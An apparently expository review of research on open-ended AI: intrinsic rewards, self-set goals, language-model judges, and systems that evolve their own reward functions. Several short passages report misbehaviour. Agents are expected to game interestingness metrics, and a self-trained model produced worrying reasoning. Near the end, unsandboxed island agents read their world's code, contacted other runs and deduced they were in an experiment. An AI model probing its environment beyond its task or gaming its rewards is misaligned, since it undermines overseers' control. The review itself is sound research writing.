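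Over 500,000 episodes, this was the only method without expert help that reached 90% success on every kind of goal. An agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. But an agent whose designers had sorted the goals into groups, with all the impossible ones together, learned even faster.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, proposed a related reward called *compression progress*. The agent keeps a record of what it has observed and a program that compresses the record. Its reward is the number of bits it saves when it improves that program:

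reward = length under the old compressor − length under the new one

Suppose a record takes 1,000 bits, and the agent finds a pattern that cuts this to 900. The agent gets a reward of 100, the number of bits saved. It gets nothing for finding the same pattern again, or for pure noise, which no compressor can reliably shorten. Schmidhuber offers this reward as an account of curiosity, science and art. It is mainly a theory, because no program can compute the best possible compression of every record. Working agents have to use a substitute, such as the fall in a neural network's prediction errors.

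### Why progress alone favours trivial variants

Neither kind of progress measures whether a new skill or pattern is worth having. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical agent that spends its life rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Every arrangement is learnable, so the agent can always make a little more progress.

Learning progress can be higher on a trivial variant of a task than on a real advance. Suppose an agent in a building game has raised its success at "collect 6 wood" from 40% to 60%, and at "make a stone pickaxe" from 0% to 5%. Its learning progress is 0.2 on the first task and 0.05 on the second. If it practises in proportion to progress, it will collect wood four times as often as it tries to make a pickaxe. After it masters collecting six pieces of wood, it can make further progress by learning to collect seven.

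Zhang and colleagues expect an agent to game any formula for interestingness. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. An agent rewarded for novelty, for example, may produce many solutions that differ only superficially. Something similar happened when Lehman and Stanley removed the outer walls of their maze.

Their alternative is to use a language model as the judge, since people often write about what they find interesting or boring, and the model has learned from that writing. OMNI combines the judge with learning progress:

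1. It regularly tests the agent and keeps two moving averages of its success on each task, one slower than the other. The size of the gap between them, after some adjustments, is the agent's learning progress. The sign doesn't matter, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting.
2. It gives each task a weight that rises with learning progress.
3. It tells the language model which tasks the agent does well and asks which others are interesting.
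4. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001, then draws tasks for practice in proportion to their weights.

In the building game, calling "collect 6 wood" boring would cut its weight from 0.2 to 0.0002. The agent would then practise making a pickaxe 250 times as often as collecting wood.

Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which players gather materials and make tools. They chose 15 interesting tasks and added 90 boring ones that repeated them with different numbers. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent would always fail. These are the median results of ten runs, counting a task as learned once the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time:

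| How the system chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Interesting or boring tasks learned, of 105 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| Learning progress and a judge | 14 | 82 | 78% |

With the language model as judge, the agent even learned more of the boring tasks, which it rarely practised, presumably because skills from the interesting tasks carried over. Replacing the language model with a perfect judge made almost no difference.

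But the researchers had decided which tasks were boring, and it is easy to spot a task that repeats another with a different number. The judge also handled synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and combinations of existing tasks. These results show that a language model can recognise redundancy, which matters a great deal in practice, but they don't show that it can pick out the most important of several new ideas.

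A third experiment used a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with two using learning progress alone and none using random choice. The comparison systems got their new tasks from a random generator, and most were too hard. GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come largely from proposing tasks the agent could do, whether or not they were interesting.

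### Letting the system write new worlds

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended this approach from tasks in an existing world to new worlds written as computer code. Their system works in a physics simulator and repeats this cycle:

1. It picks a random task from its archive and retrieves the most similar ones, including failures.
2. A language model uses these to propose a new task that should be both interesting and learnable.
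3. A language model writes code for the simulated world, the reward and a separate test of success. It gets up to five attempts to fix errors.
4. A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
5. A simulated robot trains on the task, starting from what it learned on the most similar solved one.
6. If the robot succeeds, the task joins the archive. If not, the system modifies the task and tries again, and after a set number of failures it archives the task as unsolved.

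In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then combined the gaps and moving segments in one bridge, and the robot learned to cross that too. The robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later platform tasks left out the pushing. In all, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the system rejected one as uninteresting.

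Faldor and colleagues also ran the system for 200 cycles without training a robot, assuming that the robot would learn every task. They started from three task descriptions with no moving objects, and the system generated tasks with moving platforms, levers and obstacles. To measure variety, they drew a map of all the task descriptions and counted how many of its cells each version of the system filled. Removing either the archive or the judgements of interestingness significantly reduced the variety.

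To measure progress in the runs with real training, they counted tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually solved, and that a language model rated interesting. The count kept rising for as long as they had the resources to run the system. They suggest that the system might keep inventing endlessly, but their evidence covers only short runs. Because a language model both chose the tasks and measured progress, a blind spot in the model could affect both. The test of success was also unreliable, agreeing with human evaluations only 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 participants.

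### Bayesian surprise

*Bayesian surprise* measures how far evidence moves a belief. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, use it to explore datasets without a research question from people. For a hypothesis H, the surprise is

BS(H) = D(belief after the result ‖ belief before it)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

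The system estimates a language model's belief by asking it several times whether a hypothesis H is true. Suppose GPT-4o answers "true" eight times out of ten. The formula adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false", so the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75. The system then runs a statistical test, shows GPT-4o the result and asks ten more times. If GPT-4o answers "true" only once, the estimate over both rounds falls to 10/22, or about 0.45, and the system records a surprise because the belief has crossed 0.5. With three "true" answers, the estimate would be about 0.55, and the system would not record a surprise.

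Each new hypothesis builds on a chain of earlier ones. The system favours chains that have led to surprises but also tries neglected ones. On 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, it found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods, and its rate of discovery fell very little.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared Bayesian surprise with simply asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with advanced degrees in science or technical subjects then rated 1,620 hypotheses from these searches:

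| What the search rewarded | People found it surprising | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says "surprising" | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says "interesting" | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says "useful" | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring the change in a model's belief predicted human surprise much better than prompting the model directly. But people found the hypotheses about equally interesting whichever reward the search used. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interestingness is too vague to guide discovery, and note that scientists often disagree about it. This challenges OMNI but doesn't contradict its results, because spotting that "collect 7 wood" repeats an earlier task is much easier than ranking hypotheses that are all reasonably interesting.

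Surprise depends on what the model doesn't know, so textbook facts would surprise a badly informed model. AutoDiscovery also asks GPT-4o for its initial belief without mentioning earlier discoveries, so the same finding could count as surprising again when reworded. The system merges duplicates only after the search ends. If the model instead remembered every finding, the surprises in one dataset would presumably run out.

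A search for surprises may also favour flukes, because a false result is more likely than a true one to contradict a well-founded belief. Annotators judged about 98% of 175 sampled experiments to be valid and faithfully carried out, but a sound analysis can still produce a result that doesn't hold in new data.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* rewards an agent for being in a position where its actions make a predictable difference. In a situation s, it is

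E(s) = max I(S′; A | s)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is what happens next, and I is how much information each gives about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions. If four buttons open four different doors, empowerment is two bits, enough to specify one of four outcomes. If all the buttons open the same door, or each opens a random door, empowerment is zero. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* describes keeping options open as one interpretation of this reward.

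*Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013) describes an agent in a world of blocks that took whichever action gave it the most empowerment over the next 15 steps. It built something like a staircase, which let it reach higher levels, without being rewarded for building. But with 12 possible actions per step, an exact calculation would have meant checking 12¹⁵ sequences, or about 15 quadrillion, so the researchers used an approximation. Empowerment also rewards having options more than using them, so an agent that reaches a position with many options may have no reason to leave.

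In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) compared children, adults and AI agents in Crafter. People played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal or visible score. The researchers measured empowerment, information gain and *entropy*, which is higher when a player spreads their time over more situations. In adults, all three correlated with better exploration, measured by how many milestones they reached, such as getting tools or materials. In children, entropy and empowerment did, but information gain did not, perhaps because children tried many actions that had no effect.

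In an earlier version of the study, which analysed 24 adults and 26 children, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) reported that entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. They suggest that seeking new situations may guide exploration better at first, and seeking control may guide it better later. If so, empowerment would be a promising fixed goal for long-term exploration.

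The way they calculated the two measures could produce much of this pattern by itself. They added up empowerment over all situations, whereas entropy grows with the logarithm of their number. Suppose a player finds 100 new situations every five minutes, spends equal time in all of them, and has half a bit of empowerment in each:

| Minutes | Situations found | Entropy (bits) | Total empowerment (bits) |
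|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 6.6 | 50 |
| 10 | 200 | 7.6 | 100 |
| 15 | 300 | 8.2 | 150 |
| 20 | 400 | 8.6 | 200 |

In this invented case, entropy flattens while empowerment rises steadily, even though the player discovers new situations at a constant rate. The real curves therefore don't show that novelty was running out or that players had switched to seeking control.

The study also doesn't show that empowerment causes exploration, since making a better tool gives a player more control whatever the player's motive. The researchers trained agents to seek entropy or information gain, but none to seek empowerment. Adults explored better than both kinds of agent. A direct test would compare all three rewards over much longer runs.

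Ordinary empowerment also doesn't account for new concepts. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to an agent's control over its own model of the world. They treat edits to the model as actions and the models those edits could produce as outcomes. In an experiment with 70 people, this measure best predicted how much detail they chose to observe, while ordinary empowerment best predicted which objects they acted on.

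Dai and colleagues also had a language model invent concepts for planning tasks. Their system kept a concept if it made enough new goals achievable to justify adding it. The resulting sets of concepts were smaller than those of the comparison systems and transferred better to new tasks, which is good evidence that a fixed rule can guide the invention of concepts. But the system judges a concept only by the goals it has sampled, so it could still reject one that is mainly useful for problems nobody has posed. Cao and Yang raise this concern about fixed evaluators.

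### How fixed is a language model's taste?

A language-model judge's verdict depends on its training, its instructions and the past discoveries it is shown. Adding to the list of discoveries changes only the effective objective, so "open a door" may be interesting at first and boring once the agent has learned it. Retraining the judge or rewriting its instructions is goal revision. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3 as the judge in Crafter and GPT-4 in a later experiment, so the standard changed between experiments but not within a run.

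A frozen judge has learned what people found worth writing about before its training ended. This ties it to human taste and stops it from drifting, but may also lead it to reject the clumsy first version of an important idea. Faldor and colleagues think a growing archive could help a judge generalise well beyond its training data, and leave this for future research. Earle and colleagues' Picbreeder experiment gives some reason for doubt, since Gemini's choices produced hardly more variety than random selection.

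Zhang and colleagues don't expect a frozen judge to withstand strong optimisation either. They think a generator trained to produce tasks that the judge rates as interesting would eventually find tasks that get this rating wrongly. They propose retraining the judge on new human ratings as often as necessary. Neither OMNI nor OMNI-EPIC tests this danger properly, because both use the judge to choose or filter tasks, not to train the generator.

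One could argue that the goal in this proposal is still fixed as "what people find interesting", and that retraining only corrects the measurement. That is reasonable if people supply the ratings, but if the system supplied them itself, its mistakes could become its new standard. Even with human ratings, what people find interesting would keep changing, so the goal would be fixed only in the sense that the ratings came from the same people or were collected by the same procedure.

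### When the learner stops growing, or outgrows people

A learning-progress reward can fall to zero while there is still plenty to learn. In one of Gaven and colleagues' runs, the agent had mastered picking up objects and growing plants but not yet raising animals, and it showed no progress on any goal. The reward therefore gave it no basis for choosing its next goal. Their method also picks some goals at random, which gives the agent a chance to find one where it can start improving again.

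Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that has never managed to peel an egg but handles other delicate objects well. Its learning progress on eggs is zero, yet it may only need more attempts. They suggest a language model could infer this from the robot's other skills.

The opposite can happen when a learner has no room for new skills. Suppose it can hold only two of three skills, and each time it learns one, its success on another falls from 90% to 30%. OMNI and MAGELLAN both measure learning progress as the absolute change in success rate, so forgetting and relearning would each count as 0.6. The reward would continue indefinitely while the learner cycled through the same three skills. Counting only improvements wouldn't fix this, because relearning is an improvement. Enlarging the learner might, and a larger network did help DeepMind's AdA, but continued novelty would then depend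 on continued growth as well as on the fixed goal.

A learner that does keep growing may stop finding the same things interesting as people do. Learning progress, surprise and empowerment are all measured relative to a particular agent. GPT-4o's surprises matched people's about two thirds of the time, presumably because its beliefs resembled theirs. A model with far more knowledge than any specialist might ignore findings that would astonish people and pursue others whose importance they couldn't see. Its output would then no longer be open-ended for people.

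People could instead make *human* learning progress the fixed goal, and reward a system for whatever most improves people's understanding or skill. Gaven and colleagues point out that educational software already uses learning progress to choose exercises for students, though they haven't tested their method with people. Under this goal, a discovery that nobody could learn from would earn no reward, however important it was, and the pace of invention would depend on how fast people can learn.

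## Do agents that invent their own goals have purposes of their own?

Learning progress can help an agent choose among goals, but something still has to supply the goals and decide when the agent has reached one. Autotelic agents, which set their own goals, do at least part of this work, though how much varies widely between systems.

### The autotelic loop

Colas, Karch and colleagues survey agents that invent their own goals in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020, revised for publication in 2022). They define a goal as a compact description of what the agent is aiming for, paired with a function that measures how well the agent has achieved it.

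Suppose a robot arm is learning to move a cube around a table. The loop works like this:

1. The arm observes the table and samples a goal, such as "cube at the left edge".
2. It acts. The cube ends up in the middle, and the arm stores a record of what happened.
3. It relabels the record as if the goal had been "cube in the middle", so a failure at one goal becomes a successful example of another.
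4. It scores the stored attempts with its own goal reward function.
5. It updates its policy for choosing actions.
6. It may also update its descriptions of goals, its goal reward function and the sampler that picks goals.

The last step determines how independent the agent is. The survey counts any agent that selects its own goals as autotelic, even if people fixed everything except the policy. By this standard Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, is autotelic because it chooses how to weigh curiosity against the game's score.

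The survey classifies 27 systems. In 12 of them, people wrote both the goal descriptions and the reward functions. Another nine learn the descriptions but use reward functions that people wrote, and only six learn both.

Even those six follow a training rule that their designers chose. One of them, DIAYN, practises a set of skills while a second neural network predicts from the agent's situation which skill it is using. The agent earns reward when the skill is easy to identify. Since the second network keeps learning, the reward for a skill can change, but the rule that skills should be easy to tell apart does not. As with AURORA's descriptor, a fixed procedure revises how skills are scored.

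### Making new goals out of words

Most of these agents can only choose goals that resemble outcomes they have already seen. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) tried to overcome this limit with an agent called IMAGINE. It acts in a flat simulated world with objects such as dogs, cactuses and sofas. It can move, pick things up, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies.

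A simple program acts as a caregiver. After each episode it describes what the agent has achieved, for example "grasp red lion". The agent adds the description to its list of goals and uses it to train its reward function, which learns to recognise whether a scene matches a description.

IMAGINE invents goals by swapping words. If its known goals include "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", which the caregiver has never mentioned. Agents that invented goals succeeded 76% of the time on a set of goals the caregiver never described, compared with 51% for agents that did not invent goals.

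The goal of growing plants is an example of how an invented goal can change behaviour. The caregiver's descriptions taught the agents that animals grow, and animals accept either food or water. When first asked to grow plants, the agents brought food and water equally often. Plants need water, and the agents' learned reward function rewarded them only for bringing it. Once the agents began setting themselves the goal of growing plants, they gradually learned to bring water more often.

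The agents also invented impossible goals, such as growing furniture. Only about 45% of the invented goals were achievable. When that share was lower, the agents still explored more than agents that invented no goals, but they no longer did significantly better on goals that had not been described to them. Impossible goals can therefore lead an agent to try new things without teaching it new skills.

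Nobody gave IMAGINE the goal of growing a sofa, so in one sense the goal is its own. But people wrote the word-swapping rule that produced it, and the caregiver's sentences taught the agent what counts as success. IMAGINE can also invent only a finite number of goals, because swapping words never adds a word to the vocabulary or makes a sentence longer.

### Self-set goals under a fixed reward

A system from 2026 applies the autotelic loop to artificial life. Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, trained an agent called CARL to create and steer patterns in Lenia, a simulated world made of a grid of cells. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1. At every step, it takes a weighted sum u of the cells around it and changes its own value by 0.1 × φ(u), where

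φ(u) = 2 exp(−(u − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1

Here μ is the sum at which a cell's value grows fastest, and σ sets how far the sum can be from μ before the value starts to fall. If a cell has a value of 0.5 and its sum is μ, φ is 1 and the value rises to 0.6. If the sum is 2σ away from μ, φ is about −0.73 and the value falls to about 0.43. This rule produces *solitons*, compact patterns that hold together and may glide across the grid.

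CARL samples a goal at the start of each episode, then adds or removes a little activity in a few cells at each step. It found stable solitons more often than the simpler methods the researchers compared it with, and learned to steer existing ones. A person can also choose the goal. In one demonstration, people gave directions in real time and the trained agent guided a soliton through a maze. CARL uses the same policy for goals it samples and goals a person gives it, so sampling its own goals doesn't make it attached to them.

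*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent more freedom to invent. It trains a language model to set itself programming problems and then solve them. Each problem starts with a program, an input and the resulting output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python runs the programs, rejects invalid problems and checks the answers. When the model proposes a problem, its prompt includes some of its earlier problems and an instruction to produce something different.

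The reward for proposing a problem depends on how often the model can solve it:

- If it always succeeds or always fails, the reward is 0.
- Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the success rate.

Suppose the model tries each problem eight times. A problem it solves twice earns a reward of 0.75, and one it solves six times earns 0.25. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for problems the model can barely solve, since a single success in eight earns 0.875. If the model later solves the same problem every time, the problem earns nothing. The effective objective therefore changes as the model improves, while the formula people wrote stays the same.

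With this method, a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on standard coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on its own coding problems. Larger models gained more. On tests similar to the training problems, the smallest model seemed to plateau while the others were still improving.

A version based on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced reasoning that worried the researchers, who call this an "uh-oh moment". The fixed reward depends on the difficulty of the problems, the correctness of the answers and their format, so it has little direct influence on what the model writes while working towards an answer.

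### Thirty hours on an island

In IMAGINE, CARL and *Absolute Zero*, a reward trains the agent to pursue its goals. In *Is this machine playing?*, MIT researchers Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) removed both the reward and the task. They put 13 agents on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, inside an ordinary coding assistant. The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of the island and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects.

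The agents had instructions but no assigned activity. A text file described a character called Eko, who is curious, gets bored easily and loves to explore. Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the researchers restored the island and cleared the agent's working context, leaving only its files, including one for past events and one for knowledge and techniques.

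The agents built towers, climbed, drew pictures with cubes, and invented versions of basketball and bowling. Agent 9 spelled out its name. After accidentally throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart in memory of the ring. Agent 12 made a different figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It checked a list of what it had already made and chose something not on it, such as an anchor or a butterfly. By contrast, the agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* kept setting itself tasks it had already done.

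Agent 10 recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon" but later noticed that the cycles were too short for the cube to have really flown. Although nobody had questioned the high score, the agent cancelled it and tried again under stricter rules. One could call this goal revision, because the agent changed the rule for a successful catch. It could also be a better measurement of an unchanged goal, since the goal was presumably always to catch a cube that had left the agent's hands.

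### A throw the designers did not know about

Cloos and colleagues had hidden one technique for the agents to find, throwing the rock hard enough to produce extra cubes. Several agents also found a technique the researchers didn't know existed. An object thrown in mid-jump keeps some of the agent's speed, so it flies much higher. Six agents discovered this by one count in the paper, and seven recorded it by another.

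Agent 9 tested the idea carefully. A gentle throw from the ground reached a height of 8.8 units, while the same throw during the upward part of a jump reached 25.6, well above the island's highest point at 20. The agent then reasoned that a throw on the way down should not go as high as one from the ground, and it measured a height of 8.1.

The rule the agents found was new to the researchers, but it had been in the island's code all along. The researchers had asked another AI system, OpenAI's Codex, to write the code from a general description, and Codex added the rule without a specific request.

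To see whether the 30 hours had taught the agents anything useful, the researchers gave each of them four tasks, with an hour for each. They compared them with 13 agents that had the same model but empty memory files:

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience of the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 6 |
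| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the highest point without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only four blocks | Similar scores, and every agent beat four blocks |

The model's weights never changed, so the difference had to come from the files. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by editing the files. When they deleted every mention of making cubes with the rock, Agent 2's average fell from six towers to two, and its other scores did not change. Without its notes on throwing in mid-jump, Agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest point. But it placed more objects there in the second task, apparently because it went back to carrying them, which was slower but more reliable.

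Some notes did harm. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Deleting this note made its towers taller. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a raised platform. This mistake may partly explain its long series of drawings, which could otherwise be taken for a personal taste.

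These results are good evidence that undirected activity can produce useful knowledge. They don't show that choosing one's own goals works better than following assigned ones, because no group spent the 30 hours on tasks that people had set. An agent told to practise throwing might have found the mid-jump throw sooner.

### Did the variety keep growing?

Cloos and colleagues used another language model to label each stretch of activity, then counted the different labels each agent accumulated. The list contains 25 labels, including catch-all ones such as "other sport", so the count must level off at 25 or below whatever the agents do. Drawing a butterfly and drawing a sailboat both count as "drawing". The researchers acknowledge that the fixed list limits how much variety the measure can detect.

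Other records are inconclusive. The memory files kept growing at a roughly steady rate, but longer notes don't necessarily describe new kinds of activity. From hour 15 to hour 30, Agent 9 used the same twelve cubes to lay out a different ground pattern every hour, including a sundial, a hexagram and the constellation Orion. In Taylor's terms this is exploratory novelty, since no pattern needs a new concept. After several hours, an observer could guess that another pattern was coming, but not which one.

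Without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. The thirty hours of varied behaviour therefore depended on a timer that people had set, as well as on the model and its notes, and it isn't clear how long the agent would have continued without the timer.

The description of Eko seems to have mattered less. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without it and with much shorter general instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the description but did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. The variety therefore most likely comes from how each company trained its model, although the coding assistants also differed, and the runs without the description still included the automatic messages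 and memory files.

### Shea's distinction

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) argues in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* that none of this would make an agent's purposes its own. He accepts that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but holds that current agents' purposes are imposed from outside, while living things have their own. In nature, he argues, purposes arise together with goal-directed behaviour in a way that has no counterpart in current AI. He says this remains true even when an AI system starts pursuing goals its makers didn't want, so inventing a goal or disobeying its makers isn't enough to give an agent purposes of its own.

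*Machine Intentions* describes an older doubt about machine agency, that a mere artifact can't act of its own accord because its design specification completely determines its purpose. Shea's view is less absolute. He doesn't tie purposes to biology as such, sees "tiny hints" of them in AI already, and thinks AI systems could develop further in that direction. He presents this as a choice, since people could instead keep building AI systems as increasingly powerful tools and leave living things as the only source of purposes.

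The systems in this section differ in how much people supplied:

| System | Where its goals come from | What decides whether it has succeeded | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | Swapping words in known sentences | A reward function it learns | The swapping rule and the caregiver |
| CARL | A goal generator, or a person | A reward that depends on the goal | The training loop |
| *Absolute Zero* | A model writing new problems | Python | The learnability reward and the three types of problem |
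| Island agents | A model reading its own notes | The agent's own judgement | The trained model, the messages, the resets and the island |

Shea's claim fits the first three well. CARL accepts a goal from a person as readily as one from its own generator. The model in *Absolute Zero* gets no reward for a problem it can't solve, however interesting it is, and it can't change that rule. IMAGINE's attempt to grow a sofa follows from a method people designed to produce untested combinations.

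The island is a harder case because nobody trained the agents with rewards while they were there or chose their activities. But the agents dropped their own projects when the researchers replaced the opening message with a task, and their experience helped them do it. That fits with their purposes coming from outside, but it is weak evidence, since a painter might also take a job for an afternoon even if the paintings were her own idea.

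In *Representation and Agency*, Shea also argues that an agent needs some unity of purpose, at least if its agency is explained by its internal representations. Agent 12 comes closest, with 25 sessions of drawing and a list to work from. But if a false note about jumping helped to keep it drawing, correcting that one sentence might have led it to climb the hills instead. Nobody tried this with Agent 12, and the edits to other agents' notes changed how they pursued a task, not what they chose to do when left alone. Editing the notes of an agent that is choosing its own goals would show how firmly it holds them.

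### The best reply to Shea

People also get their purposes from outside. Hunger comes from evolution, and many other purposes come from parents and teachers. If a child whose parents encouraged music grows up to love it, we don't say the love of music belongs to the parents. So tracing an agent's activities back to Anthropic's training doesn't by itself show that they aren't the agent's own.

A defender of Shea could answer that natural selection differs from training in a way that matters here. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, set out the classical view that a trait's function is whatever it did that natural selection favoured. A heart is for pumping blood because pumping kept earlier animals alive. But training also keeps or removes behaviours according to their effects, so a history of selection can't be the whole difference. The defender would have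 to add that nobody directed evolution for a purpose, while a company trains a model to be useful to its customers.

Sheepdogs are a difficult case for this answer. People bred them to herd for human purposes, yet a dog that herds children in a garden seems to be following an urge of its own. Unlike the island agents, the dog has a life that can go well or badly depending on what it does. It has to eat, rest and avoid injury, and its urge to herd belongs to an animal that was already looking after itself. An island agent loses nothing if it fails to build a tower, because the cubes return to their places at the end of the hour and the next message arrives whatever the agent has done.

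This makes Shea's conclusion more plausible for these agents, though because of their circumstances and not because of where their goals came from. Engineers could change those circumstances. If an agent had to earn its own computing time and would shut down if it failed, it would have something to lose, and it would be harder to explain why a dog has purposes of its own and the agent does not.

Having purposes of one's own is also different from being open-ended in one's goals. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has a purpose of its own on Shea's view, but its descendants may pursue the same purpose for millions of years. The island agents took up new goals every hour, apparently without having purposes of their own. So even if sustained invention requires changing goals, it doesn't follow that it requires an agent with purposes of its own.

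Goals imposed from outside are not necessarily safe either. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) say that a "truly autonomous" agent, which decides everything for itself and disregards people's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They prefer agents that set their own goals but let people influence which goals they can represent and which they choose. CARL's maze is a simple example.

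Before Cloos and colleagues put each island agent in a sandbox to isolate it from the rest of the computer, some agents read the code that defined their world, or found other runs and began interacting with them. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment, and took notes on what it might be testing. Nobody had given them these aims. The researchers would have needed to sandbox the agents whether or not these aims were the agents' own.

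## What happens when a system writes its own reward functions or improvement procedure?

The island agents invented their own activities, but this did not change any reward function. In other systems, language models write new reward functions as code or rewrite the procedure that improves the system.

### Rewards that evolve

In Habitats, the Google DeepMind framework that Bolouri and colleagues presented in November 2026, the population consists of pairs. Each pair is a reward function, written as a short Python program, and an agent that trained on it. One generation works like this:

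1. Each new reward function gets a new agent, which trains on it from scratch. Agents from earlier generations stay as they are.
2. The program scores every agent under every reward function in the population.
3. A pair survives only if no other agent does better on its reward function, and random behaviour does worse.
4. A language model, the Planner, reads the scores and decides how many new reward functions to add. For each one it picks up to three surviving parents, or none, and describes the change it wants.
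5. A second language model, the Mutator, turns the description into code. If the code doesn't run, the Mutator gets three more attempts.

Suppose a population has three pairs, with rewards for running, crawling and jumping. These scores are invented:

| Agent trained for | Running score | Crawling score | Jumping score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Crawling | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Jumping | 1 | 0 | 7 |
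| Nothing (random behaviour) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The crawling agent gets a higher running score than the agent trained for running, so the rule removes the running reward and its agent. The other two pairs remain. The rule favours rewards that an agent can learn within the training budget and that require behaviour no other agent already performs better, regardless of whether anyone wants that behaviour.

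Bolouri and colleagues measure *behavioural diversity* with the same table. They rescale each column to run from 0 to 1, calculate the distance between each pair of agents' rows, and average those distances. Two agents whose scores rise and fall together are at distance 0, and two that never score on the same reward are at distance 1. In the invented population, the crawler and the jumper are at distance 1, while the runner and the crawler are at distance 0.24.

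The card world has 32 cards numbered 1 to 8, a hand that holds one card, three places on a table, and no built-in goal. An early reward required three cards in ascending order. A later one also required equal steps between them, and another required each card to be one higher than the last. Others required a high card in the middle and a prime number on every card. In a simulation of a running animal, evolved rewards led agents to gallop backwards, crawl on their bellies or jump on the spot. Some of this is arguably expansive novelty in Taylor's terms, but each reward still combines quantities that the environment already provides.

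### Is the variety useful?

Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two simpler versions. "Direct mutation" removes the Planner and asks the Mutator to vary each survivor. "Independent generation" writes each new reward without using any parents. Final diversity is an average over four environments. The win rates come from a separate test in the card world:

| How new rewards arise | Final diversity | Win rate, 5,000 episodes | Win rate, 10,000 episodes | Win rate, 20,000 episodes |
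|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitats | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Direct mutation | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Independent generation | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The diversity scores are hard to compare because each version measures its agents against the rewards it wrote. The win rates avoid this problem because they come from ten card tasks, such as collecting three matching cards or reaching a target sum, that the researchers fixed before evolution began. They took 15 agents at random from each version's final survivors, stopped them learning, and trained a controller to choose which one acts at each step. The controller played against an agent that trained on the task from scratch for 20,000 episodes. A win rate of 0.5 means the two did equally well.

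With half as much training on each task, the Habitats controller did better than the opponent overall. But its lead over direct mutation was less than one task in ten, from three runs, and direct mutation was very slightly ahead after 5,000 episodes. The Habitats controller and its opponent both averaged 10.00 on five of the tasks, so those tasks do little to distinguish them. The comparison also omits the computation used to evolve the 15 agents. These results are fair evidence that self-written rewards can produce reusable skills, and weaker evidence that the Planner's extra diversity makes those skills much more useful.

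### Contraction, recovery and longer runs

In one run in the card world, an agent trained on a reward called "The Composite Arithmetic Solver" outperformed four specialists on their own rewards. All four pairs disappeared, and the population was left with a narrower set of behaviours. Over the next generations, the Planner and Mutator added rewards with new combinations of order, parity, divisibility and prime numbers, and variety returned.

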